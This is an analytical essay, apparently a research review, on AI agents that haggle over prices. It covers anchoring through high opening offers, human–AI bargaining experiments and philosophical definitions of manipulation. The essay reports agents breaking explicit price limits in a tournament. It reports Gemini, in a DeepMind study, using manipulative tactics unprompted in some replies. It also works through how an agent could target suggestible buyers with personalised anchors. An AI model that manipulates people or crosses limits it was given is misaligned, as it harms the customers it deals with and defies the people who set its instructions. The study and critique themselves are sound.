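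Better information didn't reliably help either. In every round of one test, the researchers gave the agent the best possible estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, based on the conversation so far. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and an ideal strategy, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Telling agents the exact answer helped Claude Opus 4.7 a great deal but still left GPT-4o-mini far behind.

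An agent that can't turn a good estimate of a buyer's limit into a better offer is unlikely to work out for itself how to exploit a suggestible person with a personalised anchor. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm could use separate pricing software to calculate an opening price for each customer and have the agent present it.

### AI agents are susceptible to anchors too

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami and colleagues told AI sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations with AI buyers. Anchoring influenced the buyers much as it influences people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less susceptible. This fits the idea that effort protects against anchoring, though a model's written reasoning and a person's deliberation may have little in common.

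The tournament results are consistent with AI buyers being anchored but can't prove it. GPT-4.1 took 39 per cent of the surplus when it bought from a copy of itself and 20 per cent when it bought from o3. The difference may come partly from o3's opening price and partly from what o3 did afterwards. A buyer could also have inferred from such a high asking price that the seller had high costs.

The sales below the seller's own limit are easier to interpret as errors. Each agent's instructions stated its limit and explicitly prohibited crossing it, so nothing it inferred from the other side's offers could justify accepting less. A person whose agent does this loses money through a mistake they never saw, even though the tactic wasn't used on a human. Software can prevent such sales by checking every deal against the limit before accepting it, but this wouldn't stop an agent from overpaying within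 its limit.

### Why people may respond differently

AI counterparts have much less reason than people to walk away from an extreme offer. In the tournament, an agent that quit got nothing, so it might as well keep talking. The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench could walk away only after several rounds, and only if the latest offer was beyond its limit, so an extreme first offer could not make it leave at once. Human buyers get angry at high openings, and they can close the app and look at another listing.

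As a seller, o3 failed to reach a deal in about 4 per cent of cases where one was possible. Freyberger and Larsen estimate a comparable rate of 37 per cent for the median product on eBay. The two settings differ in many ways, but a firm that chose its opening prices by testing them on AI buyers would probably underestimate how many customers those prices would drive away. An agent trained only against other agents could make the same mistake.

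The simulations may also underestimate the harm to people who stay. Each AI buyer received an exact limit, and a high asking price couldn't change what the item was worth to it. The camera buyer from the earlier example had no exact limit, so an anchor could lead her to buy something she shouldn't have bought. An AI buyer in the simulations could make that mistake only by breaking its instructions.

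Tactics that work on AI agents may not work on people. Warmth may have succeeded in the MIT competition partly because warm messages made the opposing AI agents concede too much. People are used to friendly salespeople and may discount the friendliness, or they may find it stranger from a machine than from a person.

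## Experiments in which people bargain with AI

*Can a Negotiator Build a Tough Impression Without Chatting?* (Liu, Vahidov and Saade, 2023) comes closest to testing whether a machine's ambitious first offer works on people. The researchers asked business-school students at a North American university to buy a laptop from a computer agent, bargaining over its price, processor, storage and memory. The agent was a simple program rather than a language model, and the two sides could exchange only offers. The agent always made the first offer, which the researchers randomly set to be worth either 100 or 80 per cent of the most it could get from a deal. Both versions would eventually accept a deal worth 30 per cent of that maximum.

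The agents that opened higher got better deals. The researchers had grouped the students by how they like to divide gains with other people. Most students cared either about the other side's gains or mainly about their own, and with both groups, agents that opened 20 points higher ended up about 11 points better off. Opening higher did not improve the agent's result with students who like to beat the other side, but there were only 22 of them, too few to rule out an effect of the same size.

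Some of those 11 points probably have nothing to do with anchoring. Each agent's demands followed a preset curve, so for much of the negotiation an agent that started at 100 per cent would have demanded more than one that started at 80 per cent. A student who settled at the same moment with either agent would have got a worse deal from the first, even if the opening number had no effect on the student's judgment. The choice between slow and fast concessions also explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the opening did.

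Liu and colleagues call a high opening offer a form of "implicit power". In the experiments between people, buyers saw people who opened high as more powerful, but Liu and colleagues report no measure of how powerful the agents seemed. They also don't mention any payment for good deals or report how many students walked away.

People have bargained with more capable agents since then, though not in experiments that varied the opening. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), MBA students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 89 sessions, a student selling a property and GPT-5 as the buyer negotiated only the price. In another 55, they negotiated a job offer. The students had course credit, feedback and a cash lottery as incentives, and about 92 per cent of sessions in each exercise ended in a deal. GPT-5 did at least as well as the trained students. The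 researchers randomised who spoke first but not how ambitious the opening was, so the results don't show whether ambitious openings helped GPT-5.

### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compared human and AI opponents. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates, bargained over how to split 100 points. The first mover made an offer. The second mover could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first mover could accept that or make a final offer. Each refusal multiplied the value of the first mover's points by 0.6 and the second mover's by 0.4. Everyone played ten rounds and earned 40 yen per point from one round chosen at random, plus a 500-yen fee. People earned 2,324 yen on average.

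A third of the participants bargained with each other, and a third bargained with GPT-5.4. The researchers told the second group which model they were bargaining with, but not what instructions it had. The remaining third also bargained with GPT-5.4, under a payment rule that could pass an agent's earnings to a person.

Rubinstein's reasoning predicts a very lopsided split in this game. In the last stage the first mover can demand all 100 points, which are worth 60 to them one stage earlier. The second mover must therefore offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which are worth only 16 to them at the start. So a purely selfish first mover should offer 16.

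GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings. But in the price negotiations between AI agents, sellers often opened with a price higher than the buyer could pay. A model that haggles hard over a price may behave quite differently when the task looks like a classic fairness game. Because GPT-5.4 hardly varied its offer, the experiment can't show how people react to an extreme one.

| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person |
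|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Negotiations that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, but overall they accepted unequal offers from GPT-5.4 and from humans equally often. With so few participants, the true acceptance rates could easily differ by nine percentage points or more. In the last five rounds, people were more willing to accept an unequal offer from GPT-5.4 than from a human.

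Participants in the second group refused 18 of GPT-5.4's 130 offers, although refusing 40 points could not leave them better off, because delay would have reduced even the full 100 points to 40. Either these participants misjudged how much they would lose by delaying, or some people will give up money to reject an unequal split from a machine.

The third group is in some ways the most realistic, since a firm's agent earns money for somebody. Its members accepted nearly every unequal offer, perhaps because a refusal might hurt another person. However, Fu and colleagues avoided saying outright that the agent's points could go to another participant. They told people that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so someone could have accepted 40 points in the hope of being paid the agent's 60. In a later survey, most participants seemed to understand the rule, but many said it hadn't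 strongly affected their decisions.

Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. The models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. A small shop that orders through a form could be in a similar position.

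### People are less generous towards a machine

A much larger experiment confirms that people make more demanding opening offers when they believe their counterpart is AI. For *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) recruited 2,234 people online in the United States and put them in groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI", but a person made every decision. The groups played ten rounds, one of which determined each player's bonus.

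In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled "Human", an average of £0.73 a round against £0.88. The gap began with the first proposals. When a "Human" player faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "Human" opponent 3.3 points and the "AI" opponent 2.4. "AI" players joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

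For half the groups, the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human, but the gap was nearly the same, at £0.15 a round instead of £0.16. So a consumer who sends an agent to haggle may get worse offers than they would in person. The result also suggests that people may answer a high opening offer from a firm's agent with a tougher counteroffer than they would send a human seller. But the players chose their own opening offers and could leave someone out, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a price that a machine had already offered.

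Two related experiments used a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 216 Americans a $4 fee plus their gains from trade, then had language models and purpose-built statistical agents play the same games. The statistical agents proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves and were often refused, yet these agents captured 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gains. In the version with three kinds of chip, people captured 59 per cent and the language model GPT-4o captured 62 per cent.

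The groups were never mixed, so nobody bargained with a machine, and that result doesn't show that extreme offers would work on people. The statistical agents accepted any trade that left them better off, however unequal, and an insulting offer couldn't make them refuse the next one. Human players proposed fairer trades to each other, presumably because they expected other people to refuse unequal trades or to refuse later ones after an insult.

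*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 participants trade chips in three games, in one of which they could privately hand any of their turns to a language model. The gains of players who weren't using the model rose by 21.6 per cent, because it proposed trades that suited both sides. So an agent that pursues its user's interests can also help the other party. But chip trading offers many such trades, whereas a buyer and a seller haggling only over the price of a bicycle have no similar way to increase their combined gains.

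### Do people discount a machine's number or trust it?

A machine's opening offer may influence a buyer less than a person's would, because she may feel no social pressure to meet a machine halfway. But it is equally plausible that the offer would influence her more, because she may assume the machine has studied thousands of sales and knows what the item is worth.

The lower offers to AI in Osaka and in the American experiment show only that people are less generous to machines, which doesn't support the first prediction. A buyer could offer an AI seller $30 less than a human one at every asking price and still raise her offer just as much for either seller when the asking price went up. Those games also couldn't test the second prediction, because everyone knew how many points there were to divide, so players couldn't learn anything from an offer about what the total was worth.

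People seem to trust an algorithm more than a person when they are unsure what something is worth. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations with shops, between businesses and between consumers. People's counteroffers stayed closer to an offer if an algorithm had made it, because they thought algorithms were precise and knew the market. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds and weaker when the researchers cast doubt on the AI. The negotiations were imagined, so nobody lost money by trusting the algorithm.

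The earlier camera example shows how expensive this trust could be. The buyer gave the $1,200 asking price a weight of 0.1 and raised her estimate from $800 to $840. Suppose she learns that the seller is an AI agent and assumes that the error in its price is 100 rather than 300, the same as in her own estimate:

weight = 100² ÷ (100² + 100²) = 0.5

She now raises her estimate to $1,000. If the agent asks the same price for every such camera, she has overestimated its worth by $200, even if she hasn't anchored. Trusting an agent's price can be a mistake, as it was with the BMW dealer's chatbot, whose offer was really a loan balance.

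The laptop experiment is weak evidence in the same direction. The higher opening gained the agent 14 points when its profile picture showed a robot, 12 when it showed a man's face, 6 when it showed a woman's, and 4 when there was no picture. The 4-point gain could be due to chance. Students may have thought that a robot knew more, or just that it wouldn't make concessions. Fewer than 50 students saw the robot and about as many saw no picture, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

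People can also learn to bargain strategically with a machine. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes an experiment by Porat in which shoppers bought goods over several rounds from an algorithm that set prices based on their earlier purchases. Shoppers held back early purchases to get better prices later, and they did this more when they knew how the algorithm worked. This result is encouraging for disclosure, although holding back purchases to get a better price is different from resisting an anchor.

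On this evidence, people probably feel less obliged to be fair to a machine but give its numbers more weight when they don't know what something is worth. The second effect is more worrying for an inexperienced buyer, but it is also less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from imagined sales.

### Anger at a machine

When people negotiate with each other, a high opening offer makes the recipient angry, and that anger is associated with more expected impasses. If people get less angry at machines, an AI agent can open high with less risk of losing the sale.

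Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that people who receive a worse-than-expected offer are more likely to buy, and more satisfied, when the offer comes from an AI agent than when it comes from a person. One of their examples is a customer who takes an Uber downtown and is then quoted three times the price for the trip back. People generally don't think a machine acts out of selfishness, so they have less reason to punish it. They also give it less credit for a good offer. Making the machine look more human strengthens the impression that it has intentions. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" for consumers and ask whether it is right to use AI to overcome their resistance to poor offers.

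The people in Osaka who negotiated with GPT-5.4 reported less anger, disappointment and confusion than those who negotiated with other people. They were also less likely to say that they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. But an offer of 40 out of 100 is not very unfair, and the experiment did not show how people would feel about an offer of 10. The low rate of failed negotiations with GPT-5.4 is also partly due to its counteroffers, which gave people an average of 58 points when it rejected their opening offers.

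Other experiments, however, suggest that people respond less favorably to AI negotiators than to human ones. Fu and colleagues report that Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than comparable offers from humans. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. Sondern and colleagues (2025) found that people who imagined negotiating a job with an AI expected to trust it less and to be less satisfied. People can dislike dealing with an AI without being angry at it, and a seller loses the sale whether a buyer avoids AI sellers or leaves a negotiation in anger.

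In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) treat it as an open question whether a domineering AI provokes the same resistance as a domineering person. The question does seem open for extreme offers, but for mildly unfair ones, the evidence leans towards people getting less angry at an AI than at a person.

How buyers react to a machine's high opening could change a seller's incentives considerably. In the earlier invented sale, opening high gained the seller only $15 on average, because the failure rate rose from 10 to 25 per cent. If buyers didn't mind a machine's high opening and the failure rate stayed at 10 per cent, the seller would expect to gain 0.90 × 260, or $234, which is $54 more than with a moderate opening. The higher risk of losing the sale, which is the main thing that discourages sellers from opening high, would be gone. The buyer's expected gain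 would fall from $180 to $126, still more than the $105 she could expect when a quarter of the deals failed, because fewer worthwhile sales would be lost.

### AI influence outside bargaining

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on manipulation by a current AI model. The experiment tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, but it did not involve haggling. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model.

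Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly told to win them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics, while in the rest they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants restated their opinion and could act on it with small sums of bonus money, for example by investing up to a dollar or a pound in the strategy they had chosen.

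Conversations with Gemini affected investments most. They changed more minds and led more people to stake their bonus than the cards did. They affected policy views less and supplement choices least. In one comparison about supplements, people who read the cards were more likely to become surer of their choice than people who talked to the version of Gemini without manipulative instructions.

A second language model checked the transcripts of the policy conversations. It found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only a goal. But the version instructed to use the tactics was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less persuasion, although people who were already resistant may have prompted more of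 them.

Several differences limit what this shows about bargaining. The participants thought Gemini was helping them learn about a subject, whereas the bicycle buyer knows the seller wants her money. Honest persuasion was also counted as success. None of the eight tactics involved naming an ambitious number, and the closest to a haggling tactic was false urgency, such as falsely claiming that another buyer is on the way.

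An agent given only a goal may apply pressure that nobody asked for, and this finding probably does carry over. A firm that tells its agent only to get a good price can't assume that the agent will do no more than name a price. Because tactics were only weakly linked to results, a tester who counts pushy sentences in an agent's messages may learn little about how much its customers overpay. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so the results of the bargaining experiments in Japan and North America may not hold elsewhere either.

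### The missing experiment

None of these studies cleanly measures how far a current model's first offer anchors a person. The laptop experiment varied the first offer, but it used an old-fashioned program and also changed the program's later demands. The experiments with current models either let the model choose its first offer or kept that offer nearly constant.

A better experiment would give people real money to buy a real item, such as a refurbished camera, and let them keep what they didn't spend. Each person would first state what the camera was worth to them and how sure they were. The agent would then open at either $900 or $1,200, chosen at random. The buyer's first counteroffer would show the effect of the opening price before any concession influenced it. After that, both versions of the agent would move to the same price and follow the same rule for conceding. The drop from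 $1,200 would look like a more generous concession, which might also raise the final price, but that is part of what a seller gains by opening high.

Half the buyers would deal with an agent they knew was AI, and half with a person who sent the same messages from a script. This would show whether people discount or trust an opening price that comes from AI. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that AI agents suit such experiments because, unlike human negotiators, they can keep the same manner through thousands of conversations. Buyers would also need to be able to buy a similar camera elsewhere at a known price, since otherwise an angry buyer would have little reason to walk away. The researchers would tell some buyers in every group that the opening price was random, to separate anchoring from reasonable learning from the price.

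If final prices had a standard deviation of $100, a study would need about 350 completed sales in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all, to reliably detect a $30 difference between the effect of a high opening offer from an AI and the effect of one from a person. Repeating the comparison with buyers who knew the opening offer was random would double the total to 2,800, only about 25% more than the 2,234 people Godazgar and colleagues recruited.

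## When hard bargaining becomes manipulation

In the bicycle sale, an AI agent opened at $1,200 for something its owner would have sold for $700. The offer was not a lie, and the buyer was free to refuse it. Whether it was manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

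The 1,200 price puts little pressure on the buyer, because a price in a chat window is easy to ignore. Thirty messages from the agent in one evening would be more pressure. The hard disagreements are about whether the price interferes with the buyer's reasoning or tricks them.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The paper mentions strategic anchoring as one of a manipulator's tools.

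The bicycle buyer can see the 1,200 and knows that the seller wants her money, but she may not notice that thinking about 1,200 has raised her idea of a reasonable price. The offer is not manipulative if manipulation requires a hidden attempt to influence her, but it may be if a hidden effect on her judgment is enough. The definition seems to fit the second reading better. However, Susser and colleagues also hold that people who learn of an influence can take it into account like any other, which is doubtful for anchoring. Most of the estate agents who valued a house in the earlier experiment denied that the listing price had affected them, and even someone who suspects an effect doesn't know how much to subtract.

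The agent must also be targeting a weakness. It does this if it asks for 1,200 because high numbers distort buyers' estimates, but not if it asks for the same price because sellers customarily leave room to come down.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation mainly harms the buyer's autonomy, her ability to make decisions for reasons she recognises as her own. They think it does so even when it leaves her better off, though a large enough benefit can justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether autonomy suffers. The dispute affects what the seller would owe the buyer. If she lost only money, refunding the extra $70 would put things right.

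### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can manipulate others openly. One example is an online marketer who understands targeted advertising well. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, and although she knows why, she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Anchoring may work like this too, since understanding it doesn't stop it from affecting people.

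Another objection is that the hidden-influence account makes whether the seller manipulates depend on how alert the buyer is. Suppose the agent sends the same 1,200 to two people and only one of them realizes how the number is influencing her. On that account, the agent manipulated the other buyer but not her, although it treated them identically. Klenk also worries that if awareness makes manipulation disappear, governments will be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

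Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do something without caring whether the chosen method shows them any reasons there may be for doing it. Asking 1,200 fits this definition if the agent would have done so whether or not the buyer could learn anything about the bicycle from the figure. An agent that based its price on the battery's condition, and explained how, would not be manipulating her.

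The problem is that the definition also covers many other cases. An opening price of 900 would be manipulative too if the agent chose it only because it tends to produce sales, and the buyer's reply of 750 might be as well. Klenk accepts this breadth but doesn't treat all manipulation as wrong, since parents often steer small children without showing them reasons. The definition identifies something missing from the agent's offer, but someone still has to decide when the omission matters. In the later *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" made manipulators sound lazy. The new word suits an agent that has tested its opening price very carefully but is indifferent to whether the price informs anyone.

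### Faulty beliefs

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. In his 2025 version, Noggle treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

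This account fits the earlier camera example well. On hearing the asking price, the buyer should have raised her estimate from $800 to $840, but she raised it to $920, which was $80 too high. An agent that opened high to cause that mistake was manipulating her, while an agent that opened high only to leave room for concessions was not, even if she made the same mistake. Philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about whether the belief has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's eyes. The two versions would give different answers about an agent that sincerely but wrongly thought the camera was worth $1,200.

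### The definition in AI testing

In their experiments with Gemini, Akbulut and colleagues used El-Sayed and others' 2024 definition of manipulation. It treats manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Anchoring is a bias, so by this definition an agent that deliberately used a high first offer to anchor a buyer would be manipulating her.

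Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the person acts against their own interests. A buyer who laughed at the 1,200 and bought a bicycle elsewhere would have suffered only process harm, which is hard to see as much of an injury. But developers have a practical reason to count failed attempts, since before release they can observe an agent's behaviour and can't yet observe its effect on customers.

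The definition covers more than the test built on it, which did not check for ambitious opening offers. An agent could pass such a test and still open every negotiation in a way the definition counts as manipulation.

The table applies the four definitions to the bicycle offer and to the same offer from an agent that first tells the buyer it opens high with everyone.

| Definition | When the 1,200 is manipulative | After the warning |
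|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | It exploits a weakness in her judgment that she could not easily notice at work | Probably not manipulative, if she now understands the effect on her |
| Indifference to reasons | The agent doesn't care whether the price tells her anything useful | Still manipulative, because the price is no more informative |
| Faulty beliefs | The agent is trying to make her overestimate | Still manipulative, if the agent expects her to overestimate anyway |
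| AI testing | The agent deliberately exploits a bias | More honest, but still manipulative if the agent relies on the bias |

### Does an agent intend anything?

All four definitions refer to what the influencer intends or cares about, so they are hard to apply to software. An agent trained to maximise profit may have learned that asking 1,200 earns more than asking 900 without representing anything about buyers' judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tests versions of a website and keeps the ones that change users' behaviour most. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers if they took too little care to prevent manipulation.

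The last answer is the most useful for negotiating agents. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. A firm that rewards its agent for profit and never looks at how the agent earns it meets that description. Sometimes the intention is explicit. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the researchers instructed every agent to anchor with aggressive opening offers. A firm that gave its sales agent the same instructions could hardly deny that it meant to anchor its customers.

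### The case for letting agents open high

Albert Carr made the best-known defence of tough tactics in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, a 1968 article in the Harvard Business Review. Carr compared business to poker. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing, because bluffing is part of the game and everyone at the table knows it. Carr argued that business likewise has its own rules, which differ from those of private life.

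Carr was defending bluffs, and the 1,200 is much milder than a bluff because it misstates nothing. One familiar convention of haggling is also that the first price is not the last. Even philosophers who think manipulation is usually wrong tend to make an exception for settings like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives misdirection in games and sports as an example of trickery that may not be wrong at all.

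The buyer also has all the same choices as before, since she can still refuse, offer 600, or buy the bicycle in the shop. Sarah Buss, another philosopher, argues that manipulation usually leaves people's autonomy intact because it depends on their making a choice. An ambitious offer depends on the buyer's choice more plainly than most tactics do.

A ban would also be unfair to the owner. Suppose the agent had to open at the 850 it expected to get. Buyers used to padded prices would assume that 850 was padded too, offer 600, and expect to settle near 725. The owner would do worse with an agent than by haggling in person, where the owner could ask for 1,200. Some padding is to be expected even among people who never anchor.

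The defence's final argument, that any opening number is an anchor, is its weakest. An agent that opens at 900 pulls the buyer towards 900, and if it asks her to go first, her own figure may anchor the sale to her disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an agent can't avoid influencing the buyer, but it can avoid choosing a number for its power to mislead her.

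### What people would let their own agents do

If high opening demands are an accepted part of negotiating, we would expect people to say they accept them. In 2000, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue published a widely used scale for measuring how people judge negotiating tactics. It classes a high opening demand as traditional competitive bargaining, separately from tactics such as misrepresentation and false promises.

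Mell, Lucas and colleagues adapted that scale for AI agents in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020). They asked Americans recruited online how willing they would be to let an agent use each of 17 tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Three were tough-bargaining tactics: making an opening demand "far greater than what you really hope to settle for", seeming to be in no hurry, and maximising one's own gains at the opponent's expense. Across three studies, this group averaged between 5.0 and 5.2. Withholding information, which includes hiding one's real bottom line, scored about the same. Misrepresentation averaged 3.5 to 3.8, and the strategic use of anger, disgust or disappointment averaged 3.2 to 3.7.

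People seem to distinguish hard bargaining from lying, and to consider a high opening acceptable. But the average covers all three tough tactics, and the high opening might be more or less popular than the other two. Respondents were also saying what they would have their own agents do. Someone may happily authorise a tactic and still resent a car dealer for using it, and the argument that bargaining is an accepted game holds only if people also accept the tactic when it is used on them.

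People were somewhat more accepting of deceptive tactics when an agent would negotiate for them. In the first study, 741 participants imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a home. Those who imagined programming an agent gave deceptive tactics an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined negotiating themselves, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. These ratings combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion. The difference appeared again in a second study of 173 people, but that study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

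More experienced negotiators endorsed more deception when they imagined negotiating for themselves. When participants imagined using an agent, experience made little difference because novices endorsed nearly as much deception as experienced negotiators. An app could therefore give its least experienced users the deceptive tactics of more experienced negotiators.

Earlier work by de Melo and colleagues had found the opposite, that people made their agents fairer than they were themselves. De Melo's participants had to specify how their agent would respond to every possible offer. Mell and colleagues suggest that this may have made them think about fairness, and that a general tactic is easier to excuse. If that's right, the design of a settings screen matters, because an owner who would tick "negotiate firmly" might hesitate on seeing that this means asking a student for $1,200.

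In the third study, 190 people chose their agent's tactics, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly belonged to another participant, and then chose again. Some faced a tough agent that began by demanding nearly everything and gradually gave way, while others faced one that made fair offers throughout. None of the agents lied. The tough agents earned 36.6 points on average and left the person with 24.7, while the fair ones earned 32.0 and left 30.0. The agents differed in their whole strategy, so the gap can't be attributed to the opening demand alone.

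People's endorsement of deception rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after they bargained with a tough agent and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after they bargained with a fair one. The rise was not statistically significant, but the fall was, and so was the difference between the two changes. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference. These results are better evidence that fair bargaining makes people less willing to deceive than that tough bargaining makes them more willing, which is what Mell and colleagues conclude. Even the effect of fair bargaining is uncertain, because the groups already differed by 0.2 before they bargained, and the gap of 0.33 afterwards is not significant on its own.

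If the effect is real, though, it weakens the case for permission. High openings would then do some harm beyond the sale itself, by making people more willing to use agents that lie.

### The case against

An anchor can work even when nobody believes it. In de Haan and Linde's bargaining experiment, people knew that a number came from an opponent who wanted a low price, and it still pulled their own price down. This is a serious problem for the comparison with poker, where a bluff works only if the other player thinks it might be true. Knowing the rules protects a card player, who can learn to call more often, but a buyer who knows that 1,200 is inflated may still pay more because she saw it.

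Many buyers don't know that much. Carr was writing about business people, who have chosen to bargain and meet the same tactics every week. A consumer who asks a company's chat assistant what a repair costs may well take the answer as a fixed price, as it would be in most shops. Suppose the bicycle agent had quoted its buyer $950. She was willing to pay up to $1,000, so if she did not realise she could haggle, she would have accepted and paid $100 more than someone who knew to ask for $850. This could happen without any anchoring. The defence that everyone expects inflated openings does not apply to her, because she didn't know she was in a negotiation.

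According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. That would explain why the same number can be acceptable from a stranger selling a bicycle and unacceptable from an adviser. Some AI agents blur this difference. A shop's assistant may spend ten minutes answering a customer's questions and helping her choose a camera, then name a price on the shop's behalf. She has good reason to treat the earlier answers as advice, and she has no indication that the price is an opening bid.

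### Scale and personal targeting

Much of the worry about AI agents concerns how many people they deal with, but scale doesn't by itself turn acceptable bargaining into manipulation. A human trader whose opening offers cost 50 customers a year $20 each takes $1,000 from them, while an agent that does the same to a million customers takes $20 million. The larger total gives a regulator a much better reason to act, but each customer has lost the same $20 to the same tactic.

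A firm's ability to learn from those numbers is more important. A trader who opens high may be following custom, but a firm that tries two openings on 10,000 customers each and keeps the more profitable one is choosing it for its effect on people. The firm could also find out whether that opening works through anchoring, and choosing not to looks like the recklessness that Baron describes. Customers have no comparable way of learning, because each sees one opening and rarely hears what anyone else was offered.

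Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology makes manipulation easier. Tracking exposes people's weaknesses, including individual ones such as money trouble or a bad mood. Software can adapt to each person during a conversation, and people stop paying attention to tools they use every day. Susser and colleagues do not measure the effect, and the evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which messages that AI had fitted to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better, and another in which personalisation added little. Both concerned persuasive messages rather than prices.

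Personalised anchors would nevertheless change the situation of suggestible buyers in a way that scale alone does not. Imagine that a camera dealer's agent can open at $1,000 or $1,400. At $1,000 it sells to 90 per cent of buyers and makes $200 on each sale, or $180 per negotiation. At $1,400 it sells to 80 per cent. Four buyers in five hardly anchor and would pay $10 more after the higher opening, while the fifth is suggestible and would pay $80 more. The dealer's expected profit per negotiation is then:

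steady buyer: 0.80 × 210 = $168

suggestible buyer: 0.80 × 280 = $224

If the agent has to make everyone the same offer, opening at $1,400 earns an average of 0.8 × 168 + 0.2 × 224, or about $179. Opening at $1,000 earns slightly more, $180, so the agent does that. The steady buyers protect the suggestible ones, because a high opening would drive too many steady buyers away and gain the dealer almost nothing from those who stayed. If the agent can tell the two kinds apart, it opens at $1,000 for steady buyers and $1,400 for suggestible ones. It then earns about $189 on average, and all of the extra profit comes from the suggestible buyers.

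With other numbers, the dealer would open high for everyone by default, and personalisation would instead spare steady buyers the high opening. But setting prices by suggestibility is hard to defend under any of the definitions. Its only purpose is to exploit a weakness, as the hidden-influence and AI-testing definitions describe, and it works by causing the kind of mistakes that Noggle's account is about. Setting prices by willingness to pay is a less clear case, because it may be unfair but doesn't depend on anyone misjudging anything.

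One reply is that buyers can have agents too. A buyer's agent can look up a thousand past sales and bargain all evening without getting tired. A buyer who negotiates for herself can still ask an agent beforehand what similar used bicycles sell for, and start with a target in mind. This is a good reply for people who have a capable agent and think of using it.

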